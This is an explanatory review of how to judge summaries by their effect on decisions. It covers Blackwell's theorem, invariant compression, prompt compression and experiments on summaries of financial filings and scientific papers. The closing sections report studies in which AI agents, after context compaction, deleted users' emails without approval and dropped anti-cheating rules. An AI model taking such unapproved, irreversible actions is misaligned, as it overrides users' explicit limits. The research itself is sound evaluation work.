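Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. They compared two models that were about equally accurate, but one also used two features whose labels had been disguised so that people could not interpret them. This model had the higher complementary value and reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. When the display highlighted the features that supplied the new information, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. The experimenters had built the complementarity into the task, so the result is a proof of concept.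 They also reanalyzed data on people trying to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%.

*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model using complementary value as the reward. The model reads a text and an existing recommendation, then lists findings from the text that would improve the decision. It earns no reward for findings that the text does not support. In a test with 232 people judging whether conversations were toxic, accuracy was 60.9% with these findings and 49.8% without them. Showing people a strong model's predictions instead did not help (48.2%), although those predictions contained the most information about the answer. To reduce noise, the method filters out infrequent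 findings. Its developers acknowledge that this can remove rare findings that matter to experts, a limitation that is relevant to allergies.

### Keeping the decision and losing the reasons

A summary that says only "Do not give penicillin" when the patient is allergic, and "Penicillin is fine" otherwise, has zero decision loss. Most doctors would still object to it because they couldn't check the advice or judge how firmly to follow it. The summary could even give a false reason, such as kidney failure, without increasing the loss. Similarly, Jeong and colleagues warn that a summarizer trained only to help predict a target can invent plausible text. To counter this, they also reward the summarizer for including information about what actually happened.

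*Task-Sufficient Contraction* (Armstrong, 2026) makes part of the objection precise. Suppose one patient has a confirmed penicillin allergy and another has only the childhood rash. Withholding penicillin is best for both, but giving it increases the loss by 100 for the first patient and by 5.5 for the second. A doctor who has run out of alternatives needs to know the difference. Armstrong proves that knowing how much worse each action is than the best one is enough to find the best trade-off between rate and decision loss at every level of loss. Knowing only the best action is enough when the reader will always take it, but not in general when the reader may make mistakes.

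Defenders of decision loss can reply that the calculation left out some of the reader's decisions. If the doctor also needs to know how certain the allergy is, the calculation can include stating a probability as one of the doctor's actions and penalize inaccuracy. Suppose the advice to withhold covers equal numbers of patients with a 10% and a 100% chance of an allergy. The best single estimate is 55%, which is wrong by 45 percentage points for each patient, so the advice alone now has a positive loss. If the penalty is logarithmic loss, decision loss becomes the information bottleneck's measure, the number of bits lost about the allergy.

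Later choices can be included in the same way. For example, the doctor may also have to decide whether to order an allergy test, which is useful for the patient with the rash and pointless for the patient with the confirmed allergy. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that adding a separate decision, with its own losses, never lowers the value of any information. Because the losses from the two decisions are added together, the decision loss of a summary can't fall either. However, adding an option to an existing decision can lower the decision loss. If the doctor can open the full record for an added loss of 0.5, the loss from omitting the allergy falls from 2 to 0.5, provided the doctor knows that the summary never reports allergies.

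The reply works only for decisions that someone has thought to include, and only if someone can state how bad a wrong choice would be. Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, studied summarizers that don't know which facts later decisions will need. An AI agent played text-based cooking games using only its latest observation and a short summary of the game so far, which a language model rewrote at every step. When a summary of at most 128 tokens contained the true facts, the agent won nearly every game. When language models chose what to keep, it won at most 17%. With 256 tokens, the agent won 20% of games when the model was simply told to summarize, and 40% when the model was also told to keep the locations of food, tools and appliances. When the agent had to carry the facts through 40 more steps, these rates fell to 2% and 22%.

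## Summaries for several readers or unknown questions

Decision loss applies to one reader with one known decision, but many summaries have several readers. A doctor, a pharmacist and a hospital kitchen may all use the same summary of a patient's record, and an AI agent may need its notes for a task it hasn't been given yet. If one summary were best for every reader, the writer wouldn't have to guess who they are. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone.

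### When every reader prefers the same summary

Write p(*z*|*x*) for the probability that a summarizing program produces summary *z* from source *x*. Summary Z₁ is a garbling of summary Z₂ if someone who sees only Z₂ could produce Z₁ from it, perhaps by adding random errors. In symbols, there is a rule λ such that, for every source *x*,

p(*z*₁|*x*) = Σ λ(*z*₁|*z*₂) × p(*z*₂|*x*)

where the sum is over all values of *z*₂. Blackwell's theorem is that two conditions are equivalent:

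1. Z₁ is a garbling of Z₂.
2. Every reader who makes the best use of a summary can expect to do at least as well with Z₂ as with Z₁, whatever the decision, the costs and the probabilities of the sources.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why the first condition implies the second. A reader who has Z₂ can apply λ to it and then act exactly as a reader of Z₁ would. The converse is much harder to prove. Economists call this relation *Blackwell dominance*, and *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) says it is still the standard way to compare sources of information.

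*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes by Liang (2022), gives an example in which a test for which of two states is true is right three quarters of the time. One reader sees one result, and another sees two independent results. One result is a garbling of two, because the second reader can ignore the extra one. If both states are equally likely and the reader only has to name the right one, the extra result doesn't help. When the results agree, the reader gives the same answer as before, and when they disagree, the reader can only guess. A reader for whom one kind of mistake is worse than the other might gain from the second result, and no reader would do worse with it.

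Liang also notes that the second condition needs checking for only one set of probabilities, as long as that set gives every possible source some chance of occurring. If one summary is at least as good as another for every decision in a hospital where 2% of patients have an allergy, the same is true in a hospital where 10% do.

Every summary is a garbling of its source, so an ideal reader never does better with the summary. The summary is as good as the source for every reader only if the source is also a garbling of the summary, meaning that someone could rebuild the source from the summary without error. So if two possible sources could produce the same summary, that summary is worse than the source for some decision.

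In the patient record example, suppose one summary gives only the patient's allergy status and another gives only their meal preference (vegetarian or not). These facts are independent, so nobody can derive either summary from the other. Suppose also that the loss is 100 for an allergic reaction, 5 for needlessly withholding penicillin, and 1 for a wrong meal.

| Summary | Information, bits | Doctor's decision loss | Kitchen's decision loss |
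|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy only | 0.141 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Meal preference only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1.141 | 0 | 0 |

The third summary dominates the other two, which Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank against each other. The allergy summary would come out ahead if we added up the losses, but that requires measuring the doctor's and the kitchen's losses on a common scale.

Two readers can disagree even about summaries of the same fact. Suppose program A misses a fifth of allergies and never invents one, while program B reports every allergy but invents one for a fifth of the patients who have none. With the losses given above, a doctor's expected loss is 0.4 with program A and 0.98 with program B, so that doctor should choose A. A second doctor, who assigns a loss of 1,000 to a reaction, should choose B, because the expected loss with A rises to 4 while the expected loss with B stays at 0.98.

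### More information and fewer cures

If one summary dominates another, it also conveys at least as much mutual information about the source. Mutual information is convenient because it ranks every pair of summaries, but a higher rank does not imply dominance. Rauh and colleagues give an example in which the summary with more information leads to worse decisions.

In medical terms, a patient has either a virus, infection A, or infection B. Drug A cures only infection A, drug B cures only infection B, and neither drug helps against the virus. The doctor sees only a 0 or a 1 from one of two summarizing programs and can then prescribe one drug.

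| Condition | Probability | Output of program 1 | Output of program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 3/8 | 0 in two thirds of cases, otherwise 1 | Always 0 |
| Infection A | 3/8 | 0 in two thirds of cases, otherwise 1 | 0 in one third of cases, otherwise 1 |
| Infection B | 1/4 | Always 1 | Always 1 |

Before the doctor sees a summary, the condition has an entropy of 1.561 bits. Each program writes 0 for half of all patients and 1 for the other half. With program 1, a 0 leaves the virus and infection A equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A 1 leaves probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which is 1.5 bits. The average is 1.25 bits, so program 1 conveys about 0.31 bits.

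With program 2, a 0 leaves a 3/4 chance of the virus and a 1/4 chance of infection A, which is 0.811 bits of uncertainty. (The paper prints 0.415, but its table of probabilities gives 0.811.) A 1 leaves infections A and B equally likely, which is 1 bit. The average uncertainty is 0.906 bits, so program 2 conveys about 0.66 bits, more than twice as much as program 1.

The doctor's best policy with program 1 is to prescribe drug A after a 0 and drug B after a 1. Each choice works half the time, so half of all patients recover. With program 2, drug A works for a quarter of the patients with a 0, and either drug works for half of those with a 1, so only 3/8 of all patients recover. A doctor with no summary could also cure 3/8 by prescribing drug A to everyone, so the 0.66 bits from program 2 don't help with this decision.

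Program 2 is mostly useful for identifying patients with the virus, whom neither drug can help. Among patients with infection A or B, program 1 conveys 0.42 bits about which one they have, and program 2 conveys 0.17. Program 2 would be better for an official counting virus cases. Mutual information can't determine which program is better unless the use is stated. But too little of it guarantees errors on some questions, as in the bound that Darrin and colleagues proved.

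### Guarantees for a set of questions

A writer who can't serve every conceivable reader might still be able to serve a limited group. The distortion measure that Dubois and colleagues use, the worst-case increase in prediction error over a set of tasks T, is designed for this:

D = max over Y in T of (R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X])

where R[Y|Z] is the lowest average logarithmic loss that anyone can achieve when predicting Y from Z, and R[Y|X] is the same for the source X. The difference is called the excess risk. If D is zero, the compressed version is as good as the source for every task in the set.

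Calculating D directly would require a complete list of the tasks, which people rarely have when they compress something. Dubois and colleagues instead specify which differences between sources don't affect any of the tasks. Sources that differ only in these ways are equivalent. For example, whether a photograph shows a dog usually doesn't depend on its brightness, so a photograph and a slightly brighter copy are equivalent, and the tasks are called invariant to brightness.

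A maximal invariant M(X) is a label that is the same for equivalent sources and different for all others. Predicting M(X) is itself one of the invariant tasks, and it is the hardest. The source tells a reader nothing about any other task in the set beyond what M(X) does, so no task can lose more than the uncertainty about M(X) that remains after the reader sees Z. The worst-case excess risk is equal to that uncertainty. If the user tolerates an excess risk of δ bits, the lowest possible rate is

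Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ

until it reaches zero. Prediction without any loss takes H[M(X)] bits.

For example, a record of 100 fair coin flips has an entropy of 100 bits. If nobody will ask about the order of the flips, two records with the same number of heads are equivalent, so M(X) is the number of heads. Its entropy is about 4.4 bits, which is enough to answer any question that doesn't depend on the order.

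In the patient record, the doctor needs the allergy status and the kitchen needs the meal preference. Records that agree on both facts are equivalent, so M(X) is the pair of facts and a summary without loss takes 0.141 + 1 = 1.141 bits. The summary can omit the two remaining routine facts. Each reader who needs another independent fact adds that fact's entropy to the total, while a second doctor with the same question adds nothing. If readers may ask any question, no two different records are equivalent. M(X) is then the record itself, and the summary must keep all of it, at the full rate of 3.141 bits.

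The guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero. With a tolerance of 0.141 bits, the doctor and the kitchen could receive a summary that gives only the meal preference, because leaving out the allergy adds only 0.141 bits to the worst-case loss. The worst case is taken over tasks, but each task's loss is averaged over patients and still doesn't reflect harm. This problem disappears at zero tolerance. Dubois and colleagues prove that the rate for lossless prediction is H[M(X)] for any loss function commonly used in machine learning.

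Their experiments show how much the choice of equivalence matters. They compressed images of handwritten digits three times, each time treating more images as equivalent, but never images of different digits. Each image took 185.3 bits the first time, 79.0 the second and 5.7 the third. In theory, the digit alone takes 3.3 bits.

In a larger test, Dubois and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and treated photographs as equivalent if they could share a caption. Their compressed versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, needed about 1,100 times fewer bits than JPEG files. A classifier using them was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a model that used the full images. The questions in these tests were mostly about what a picture showed, which a detailed caption would normally mention. The researchers warn that it might be impossible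 to trace the outlines of objects from the same compressed versions. Lost detail can't be recovered if the tasks change, so they suggest keeping one original.

The safest version of this method for text treats two records as equivalent if they state the same facts in different words. A summarizer could then remove repetition and wordiness, but no facts. Before it can remove facts, someone has to say which ones no reader will need.

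### Compressing before or after the question

A summarizer that knows the reader's question has to answer only that question. Suppose one reader will ask about one of the four facts in the patient record, each with equal probability. A summary written before the reader asks needs 3.141 bits to answer every possible question, while one written afterwards needs only 0.785 bits on average. Researchers who shorten texts for language models call the first approach query-agnostic and the second query-aware.

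Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, calculate how much it helps to know the question. A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model, and a compressed prompt is a shorter version that the model, though not necessarily a person, can use. For a prompt X, a question Q, a correct answer Y and a compressed prompt Z, the query-agnostic limit is

D*(R) = min E[d(Y, model's answer from Z and Q)], subject to E[length of Z / length of X] ≤ R

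The minimum is over all rules for producing Z from X. In the query-aware version, the rule can also use Q. At a given rate, the query-aware minimum is never higher than the original, because rules that don't use Q are still allowed.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all straight-line functions of the unknowns. The unknowns are the probabilities with which each prompt gets each compressed version. Nagle and colleagues solve it by choosing a weight for length, finding the version of each prompt with the lowest sum of distortion and weight times length, and repeating this for different weights. The limit that Arda and Yener derived is measured in information and may not be achievable, but some compression rule always achieves the limit computed here. Because the language model is fixed, this limit also describes one particular reader,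 including its mistakes.

To calculate the limits exactly, Nagle and colleagues used strings of four to ten binary digits and seven questions, such as how many 1s a string contains and whether it is a palindrome. The reader was Mistral 7B, a small language model that they had trained further on such examples. Most existing compression methods were far from the limits. Only their own method, Adaptive QuerySelect, beat the best possible query-agnostic rule. It uses the question to estimate whether each token is worth keeping and keeps all those that score above a threshold, so difficult questions can get longer prompts. Two other query-aware methods did not beat the query-agnostic limit, so having the question is not enough if the method uses it badly.

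The benefit also depends on the question. In these strings, each digit usually repeats the one before it, so the most surprising digits are those where the string changes. For one of the seven questions, those digits also mattered most, and methods that kept surprising tokens did well without knowing the question.

Nagle and colleagues then tested ten short English prompts with four questions each. The best compressed prompts gave much better answers than the full prompts, with about 70% fewer tokens when the compressor had the question and about 40% fewer when it didn't. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes an ideal reader, because irrelevant words can worsen a real model's answers. But the calculation used the correct answers to find the best version of each prompt, so a compressor without them would probably do worse. With only 40 questions, some versions may have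 been selected because they happened to trigger the right answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, Nagle and colleagues could only approximate the limits, but existing methods still fell well short of the approximation that used the question.

Compressing a text after the question arrives requires keeping the full text and processing it again for each question. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) points out that query-aware methods produce a different text for every question, so a service can't store one processed version and reuse it. A query-agnostic version can be prepared in advance. *EnComp* (2026), which presents a query-aware method, recommends compressing in advance when the collection of documents is fixed and the model can learn to read the compressed form. It recommends waiting for the question when the evidence has to fit that question, when people need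 to inspect the selected text, or when the model that reads it must stay unchanged.

Compaction replaces an AI agent's long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. The agent usually knows its current question at that point, but it often has to compact before it knows the later questions it will also use the summary for. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tests how well compaction serves those later questions. It compares methods that keep what the current question needs with random deletion and with methods that ignore the question.

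On MultiRC, a reading test with several questions about each passage, three methods that select text for the current question were more accurate on that question than random deletion at a 25% budget. None had a detectable advantage on later questions on average, though a small one may have been missed. Later questions benefited only when their answers depended on the same evidence as the current one, as the theory predicts.

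### When only the summarizer knows the reader

*Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion* (Mahmood and Wagner, 2021) addresses a related engineering problem, compressing data for users with "discordant notions of distortion." Some people prefer a sharp picture with invented detail, and others prefer a blurry one with no invented detail. The designer has to build the system before knowing which distortion measure applies. The encoder receives the measure only when the data arrive, and the decoder never receives it directly.

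If there are *m* possible measures, the designer can prepare one code for each, and the encoder can start its message with a label identifying the code it used. The label takes about log₂ *m* bits, so serving eight kinds of user adds 3 bits per message, which is negligible when the message is long.

There are infinitely many possible measures, however, and a label can't list them all. Mahmood and Wagner show that many of them are interchangeable. Two measures, each with its own tolerance, need different codes only if some reconstruction is acceptable under one but not the other. For messages of *n* symbols, the number of groups of interchangeable measures grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, so the label's length grows only with the logarithm of *n* and the label bits per symbol approach zero. Their follow-up, *Minimax Rate-Distortion* (2022), proves that a single system can approach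 the rate-distortion function uniformly over all sources and all measures whose penalties stay below a fixed maximum, but it doesn't show how quickly in this general case.

Each message in these results meets the requirements of only one measure, so the results do not provide one summary for everyone. The system is universal in that it can produce a message for either the doctor or the kitchen, but the encoder must be told which of them will read it. The setting therefore resembles query-aware compression. The theorems also assume that symbols are independent and that distortion is an average over single symbols, and neither is true of documents and their meaning.

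The label is still a useful idea for text. A heading such as "For the pharmacist: drugs and allergies only" takes only a few words and lets other readers see that the summary may lack what they need. It also lets them see which rule produced the summary. Blackwell's theorem and the calculations of decision loss both assume that readers know this rule.

### Restricting the readers

A summary that leaves out facts cannot be as good as its source for every reader. To guarantee that it is as good for some readers, one has to limit who they are or what they want. The simplest way is to list the readers' questions and keep every fact needed to answer any of them, as the 1.141-bit summary does. Another way is to specify the differences that no reader cares about, and this doesn't require a list of questions. Neither guarantee covers a reader with a question that the method didn't allow for.

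If the loss from any single mistake is capped, a weaker guarantee holds for all questions. Suppose a summary omits only the allergy, and its reader assumes "no allergy" and then acts as if reading the full record. The reader makes the right decision for 98% of patients. If no mistake causes a loss greater than 100, the average loss is at most 0.02 × 100 = 2, whatever the decision. The doctor who prescribes penicillin has an average loss of exactly 2. Omitting a routine fact gives a limit of 0.5 × 100 = 50, so omitting the allergy again looks better under this guarantee. The limit also rises in proportion to the largest possible loss from a mistake.

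Statisticians call the general form of this idea deficiency, a measure of how far one source of information is from being a garbling of another. For finite problems, solving a linear program shows whether an exact garbling exists, but Rauh and colleagues note that a negative answer doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Deficiency measures that shortfall. Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, write that most pairs of sources can't be ranked exactly in practice. They prove that one version of deficiency equals the increase in the lowest achievable logarithmic loss. That version gives a guarantee in bits, which has the same weakness as the tolerance δ.

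Restricting how readers use the information also helps. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) considers a decision-maker who sees the whole distribution of signals from a population, doesn't know how common each state is, and judges each action by its worst possible payoff. For such a decision-maker, one source is at least as good as another exactly when it can detect every difference between populations that the other can. This rule ranks more pairs of sources than Blackwell's does.

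For example, suppose program A misses a fifth of allergies, and program B wrongly reports allergies for a fifth of patients who have none. The programs are equally good for a health official who wants to know how many patients are allergic. Given enough summaries, the official can correct for either program's known error rate and find the true number. The two doctors who disagreed about these programs can't do this, because each has to treat one patient from one summary. Even the official can't rank the allergy summary against the meal summary, since neither gives any information about the fact in the other.

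Keeping the source available, as Dubois and colleagues suggest for images, removes the need to restrict the readers. A hospital could guarantee its summary for the doctor and the kitchen, state that it covers only allergies and meals, and let anyone with another question request a new summary from the full record.

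## Experiments that compare decisions made with and without the full text

Decision loss is the extra expected cost of acting on a summary instead of its source. Calculating it requires a list of actions, costs and probabilities, but an experiment can instead measure how often the summary changes a reader's decision. The reader decides first from the full source, then from the summary alone. The share of sources for which the two decisions differ is the decision flip rate. People can't forget the source before they read the summary, so experimenters often use language models as readers. A model can read the summary with no memory of the source, and can do both readings for hundreds of documents.

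### Investment decisions from company filings

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. All the documents came from companies in the S&P 100 stock index. Language models condensed each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as readers. Each judged from the text alone whether the company's shares were likely to lose more than 5% in the next quarter ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull") or do neither ("neutral"), and gave a probability for each outcome.

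Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and counted the most probable outcome as the decision. They also measured how far the probabilities moved, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p(*v* | summary) − p(*v* | source)|

The sum is over the three outcomes *v*. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a summary lowers the probability of "bull" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "neutral" by the same amount, the distance is 0.3, but the decision is still "bull". If "bull" falls from 0.45 to 0.40 while "neutral" rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the distance is only 0.05, but the decision changes to "neutral".

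| What the reader saw | Flips, filings | Flips, calls | TVD, filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% | 0.050 |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | 0.153 |
| A merger of two models' plain summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% | 0.121 |
| A summary told to keep qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% | 0.096 |
| An audited choice between two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% | 0.096 |

The first row measures noise, because a model can make a different decision when it rereads the same text. For the plain summary, the model had to give the 20 most material facts. For the summary that keeps qualifiers, it also had to include the comparisons, caveats and offsetting facts that affect how a reader should interpret each point. For the last row, two models each wrote a summary with qualifiers. Wherever the two summaries disagreed, an AI agent searched the source and chose the one that overstated the evidence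 less.

Telling the summarizer to keep qualifiers clearly helped on filings, but the improvement on earnings calls was small and not statistically significant. The audit's advantage over a single summary that kept qualifiers was also small, and it was not significant for either type of document. Even the best method flipped nearly a fifth of decisions. Flips stayed well above the noise level when summaries were allowed up to 40 bullets.

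The choice of summarizer also affected decisions. Lee and colleagues compared plain summaries by four models and found that summaries from any two models led to the same decision for only about 75% of documents. Some models moved decisions about a company toward "bear" and others toward "bull", so an investor who relies on one model may get a consistent slant as well as random errors.

### Flips and losses

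The flip rate counts every changed decision equally, so a switch between two almost equally good investments counts as much as a potentially fatal change in whether a patient is given penicillin.

In the patient record example, a doctor whose summary never mentions allergies gives penicillin to everyone, while a doctor with the full record withholds it from the 2% of patients who are allergic. The flip rate is 2%, less than the 7% that Lee and colleagues measured when their readers reread the same filing. Replacing the record with the summary lowers the doctor's probability of an allergy from 1 to 0.02 for an allergic patient and raises it from 0 to 0.02 for anyone else. The average total variation distance is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.039, which is also below the noise level for filings. With a reader as inconsistent as these models, an experimenter would need thousands of randomly chosen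 records to detect the omission reliably. Testing only records that list an allergy would reveal it at once, but the experimenter would first have to suspect that allergies were the problem.

The flip rate also treats the decision from the full text as correct. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption in a commercial product that forecasts share prices, by measuring how well its predictions ranked companies' later returns. The accuracy score was 8.3% higher with audited summaries than with the full documents, and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries, so plain summaries scored about 13% lower than the full documents. An ideal reader could never gain from losing text, but this forecasting model did with audited summaries, so some flips probably corrected a mistake.

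### Headlines without their qualifiers

To find out why decisions changed, Lee and colleagues had a language model split each source into single facts and label them. "Headline" facts carry the main signal for an investor, such as a rise in revenue. "Context" facts help the investor interpret a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a one-time sale. The rest are boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets and the summaries kept most of the context.

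In one call, executives of the defense company Lockheed Martin said they couldn't yet quantify the business they might win from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defense system. The company had also recorded losses on older helicopter and missile programs, and the executives couldn't guarantee that there would be no more. One summary listed munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning about older programs. A second summary kept both qualifications. The reader chose "neutral" after reading the source and after reading the second summary, but "bull" after reading the first summary.

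Lee and colleagues used an add-back test to check whether missing context caused the flips. They took the plain summaries that had changed a decision, appended the context facts those summaries had left out, and had the reader decide again. This restored the original decision for 37% of the flipped filings, compared with 16–19% when they appended the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Adding any text thus reverses some flips, but adding the missing context reverses about twice as many. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, at 33% against 19–27%.

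Most flips remained after the context was added back, so missing context is only part of the explanation. The labels are also slightly circular, because the labeling model had to judge whether the reader would interpret a headline differently without the fact. "Context" therefore already includes a guess about which facts affect the decision.

A similar problem affects the comparison between prompts. The plain prompt allowed only one fact or figure per bullet, which left little room for qualifiers. The other prompt included instructions to keep qualifiers, but it also named the decision the reader would make and included an instruction to preserve that decision. The drop from 31.5% to 21.2% may therefore come partly from naming the decision, much as the information bottleneck works by naming a relevance variable.

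Summaries of scientific research lose qualifiers too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- It dropped the quantity from a finding, so that a result about some patients became a claim about patients in general.
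- It put a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Among summaries produced from a simple request, the number was 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 89 for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 for Claude 2.

A text can be shortened without these losses. Peters and Chin-Yee also collected expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

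Asking for accuracy often made the summaries worse. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, its count rose from 65 to 80, and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The prompt that worked better for Lee and colleagues named the details to keep, which a general request for accuracy doesn't do. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test whether the broader claims changed anyone's decision.

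An overgeneralized conclusion is an error of both omission and commission. If a trial helped some adults under 50 and the summary says that the drug helps patients, the summary omits the age limit and claims more than the trial supports. A fact-checker could catch that unsupported claim, whereas the omission of the Lockheed warning left no unsupported claim to catch.

### Swapping the memory of one paragraph

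Adding facts back to a summary also changes its length and wording, which could affect the reader. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) avoided this problem by changing a model's internal memory instead of the text.

The model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, keeps two records of its input. One stores every token, and the model can access any of them through a mechanism called attention. The other has a fixed size, and the model updates it after each token. Liu and Liu call this second record a "running summary", although it consists of numbers rather than readable text. Like a written summary, it has to compress everything that came before.

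For each of twelve companies, they prepared filings that were identical except for one paragraph. In one version, the paragraph described a specific financial risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaking. In the other, neutral text of the same length took its place. The paragraph's influence is the difference it makes to the model's tendency to recommend selling the shares. The transplant then had three steps:

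1. The model read both versions up to the end of the paragraph.
2. Liu and Liu combined the token record from one reading with the running summary from the other.
3. The model read the rest of the filing, which was the same in both versions, and made its recommendation.

When the filing described the risk but the running summary came from the neutral version, about 65% of the risk paragraph's influence disappeared. In the opposite swap, a running summary from the version with the risk recreated 44% of that influence, even though the filing never mentioned the risk. The text stayed the same in each comparison, so differences in wording can't explain these effects.

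The transplant itself also disturbs the model. Swapping the running summaries of two neutral versions moved the recommendation 37% as much as the removal did and 54% as much as the recreation did. But these movements had no consistent direction, while the real swaps worked in the expected direction for ten of the twelve companies. In a separate test, blocking the model's attention to the paragraph removed 44–48% of the paragraph's influence. The risk therefore reaches the decision through both records. Their shares don't have to add up to 100%, because each record affects the other as the model reads.

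Liu and Liu also had the model take notes on each part of a filing, under a length limit, and then decide from the notes alone. The risk no longer influenced the decision, even in filings of only 2,000 tokens. The model left it out of its notes in all 24 tests at that length and in 21 of 24 tests at 128,000 tokens. It had mostly filled the notes with revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each part and run out of room.

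Having the model read the full filing was not a reliable alternative. In a 2,000-token filing, the risk paragraph raised the probability of a "sell" recommendation by 3.2 percentage points. When unrelated text extended the filing to 128,000 tokens, the effect fell to 0.4 points, no more than an irrelevant paragraph would produce. Yet the model answered correctly for all twelve companies when Liu and Liu asked about the risk directly, so it had access to the fact but didn't use it when making its recommendation.

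This weakens any experiment that uses the decision made from the full text as its standard. If the reader ignores a risk in the source, leaving that risk out of the summary doesn't change the decision, and the flip rate counts the omission as harmless. A stronger reader reduces the problem. The paragraph still influenced a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. Having the 9-billion-parameter model answer a question about the risk just before deciding, with the filing still available, also helped, raising the paragraph's influence at that length to 8.5 points.

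### Rules that disappear during compaction

When an AI agent works from a compacted history, a model reads the summary, so an experiment with a model reader tests that use directly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent that could list, read and delete emails in an inbox. They told it to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." When the agent's history exceeded 100,000 tokens, a model compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on but did not authorize any deletions. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions.

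The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule by making deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). This comparison is more informative than the one between 0 and 30, because the message to continue came only after compaction and could itself have encouraged deletions. Restating the rule in that message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent evidently sometimes ignored the rule even when it had been restated, so omission doesn't explain every deletion.

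Wang and colleagues then tested 15 rules of different kinds, such as limits on what the agent may do or how it should write. They inserted each one into long histories of chats, tool use and online research. On average, compaction preserved only 17% of the rules. This figure counts whether the rule still appears in the summary. To measure its effect on behavior, they gave a model a choice between two responses, one of which complied with the rule, and calculated

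effective retention = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

where each *c* is the share of compliant choices. For c_comp, the model sees a compacted history that originally contained the rule. For c_full, it sees a full history that never contained the rule, and for c_ub it sees a compacted history with the rule added at the end.

The subtraction is necessary because a model may comply by chance or habit. Suppose it makes the compliant choice 50% of the time without the rule, 95% of the time with the rule added at the end, and 59% of the time after ordinary compaction. The effective retention is then (59 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 20%. A result of 0% means the rule no longer affects behavior, and 100% means compaction has not weakened its effect. Like decision loss, the formula compares a reader's decisions with and without a piece of information, but it counts every violation equally.

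Retention varied with the model and the setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the setting. Shorter histories helped, as did placing the rule near the end or calling it important. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 real rules from requests to coding agents, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Their remedy is to store rules separately. A small language model copies any rule it finds in each user message into a list, which the system attaches to the compacted history. The list contained 90–95% of the rules, and compliance rose by about 40 percentage points, to between 93% and 96%. Rules on the list no longer compete for space with notes about the task. The method depends on deciding in advance that users' rules matter, so it wouldn't protect an important fact that turned up in a document or a tool's output.

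An agent's success at its task can hide these losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long assignments that included reproducing research papers and rebuilding software. They varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens of history. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can take in about a million tokens, barely changed. On the research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

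The software assignment came with three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or build its version from the original. On average, about one of these rules was missing after the first compaction and about two by the tenth, even though the compaction instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

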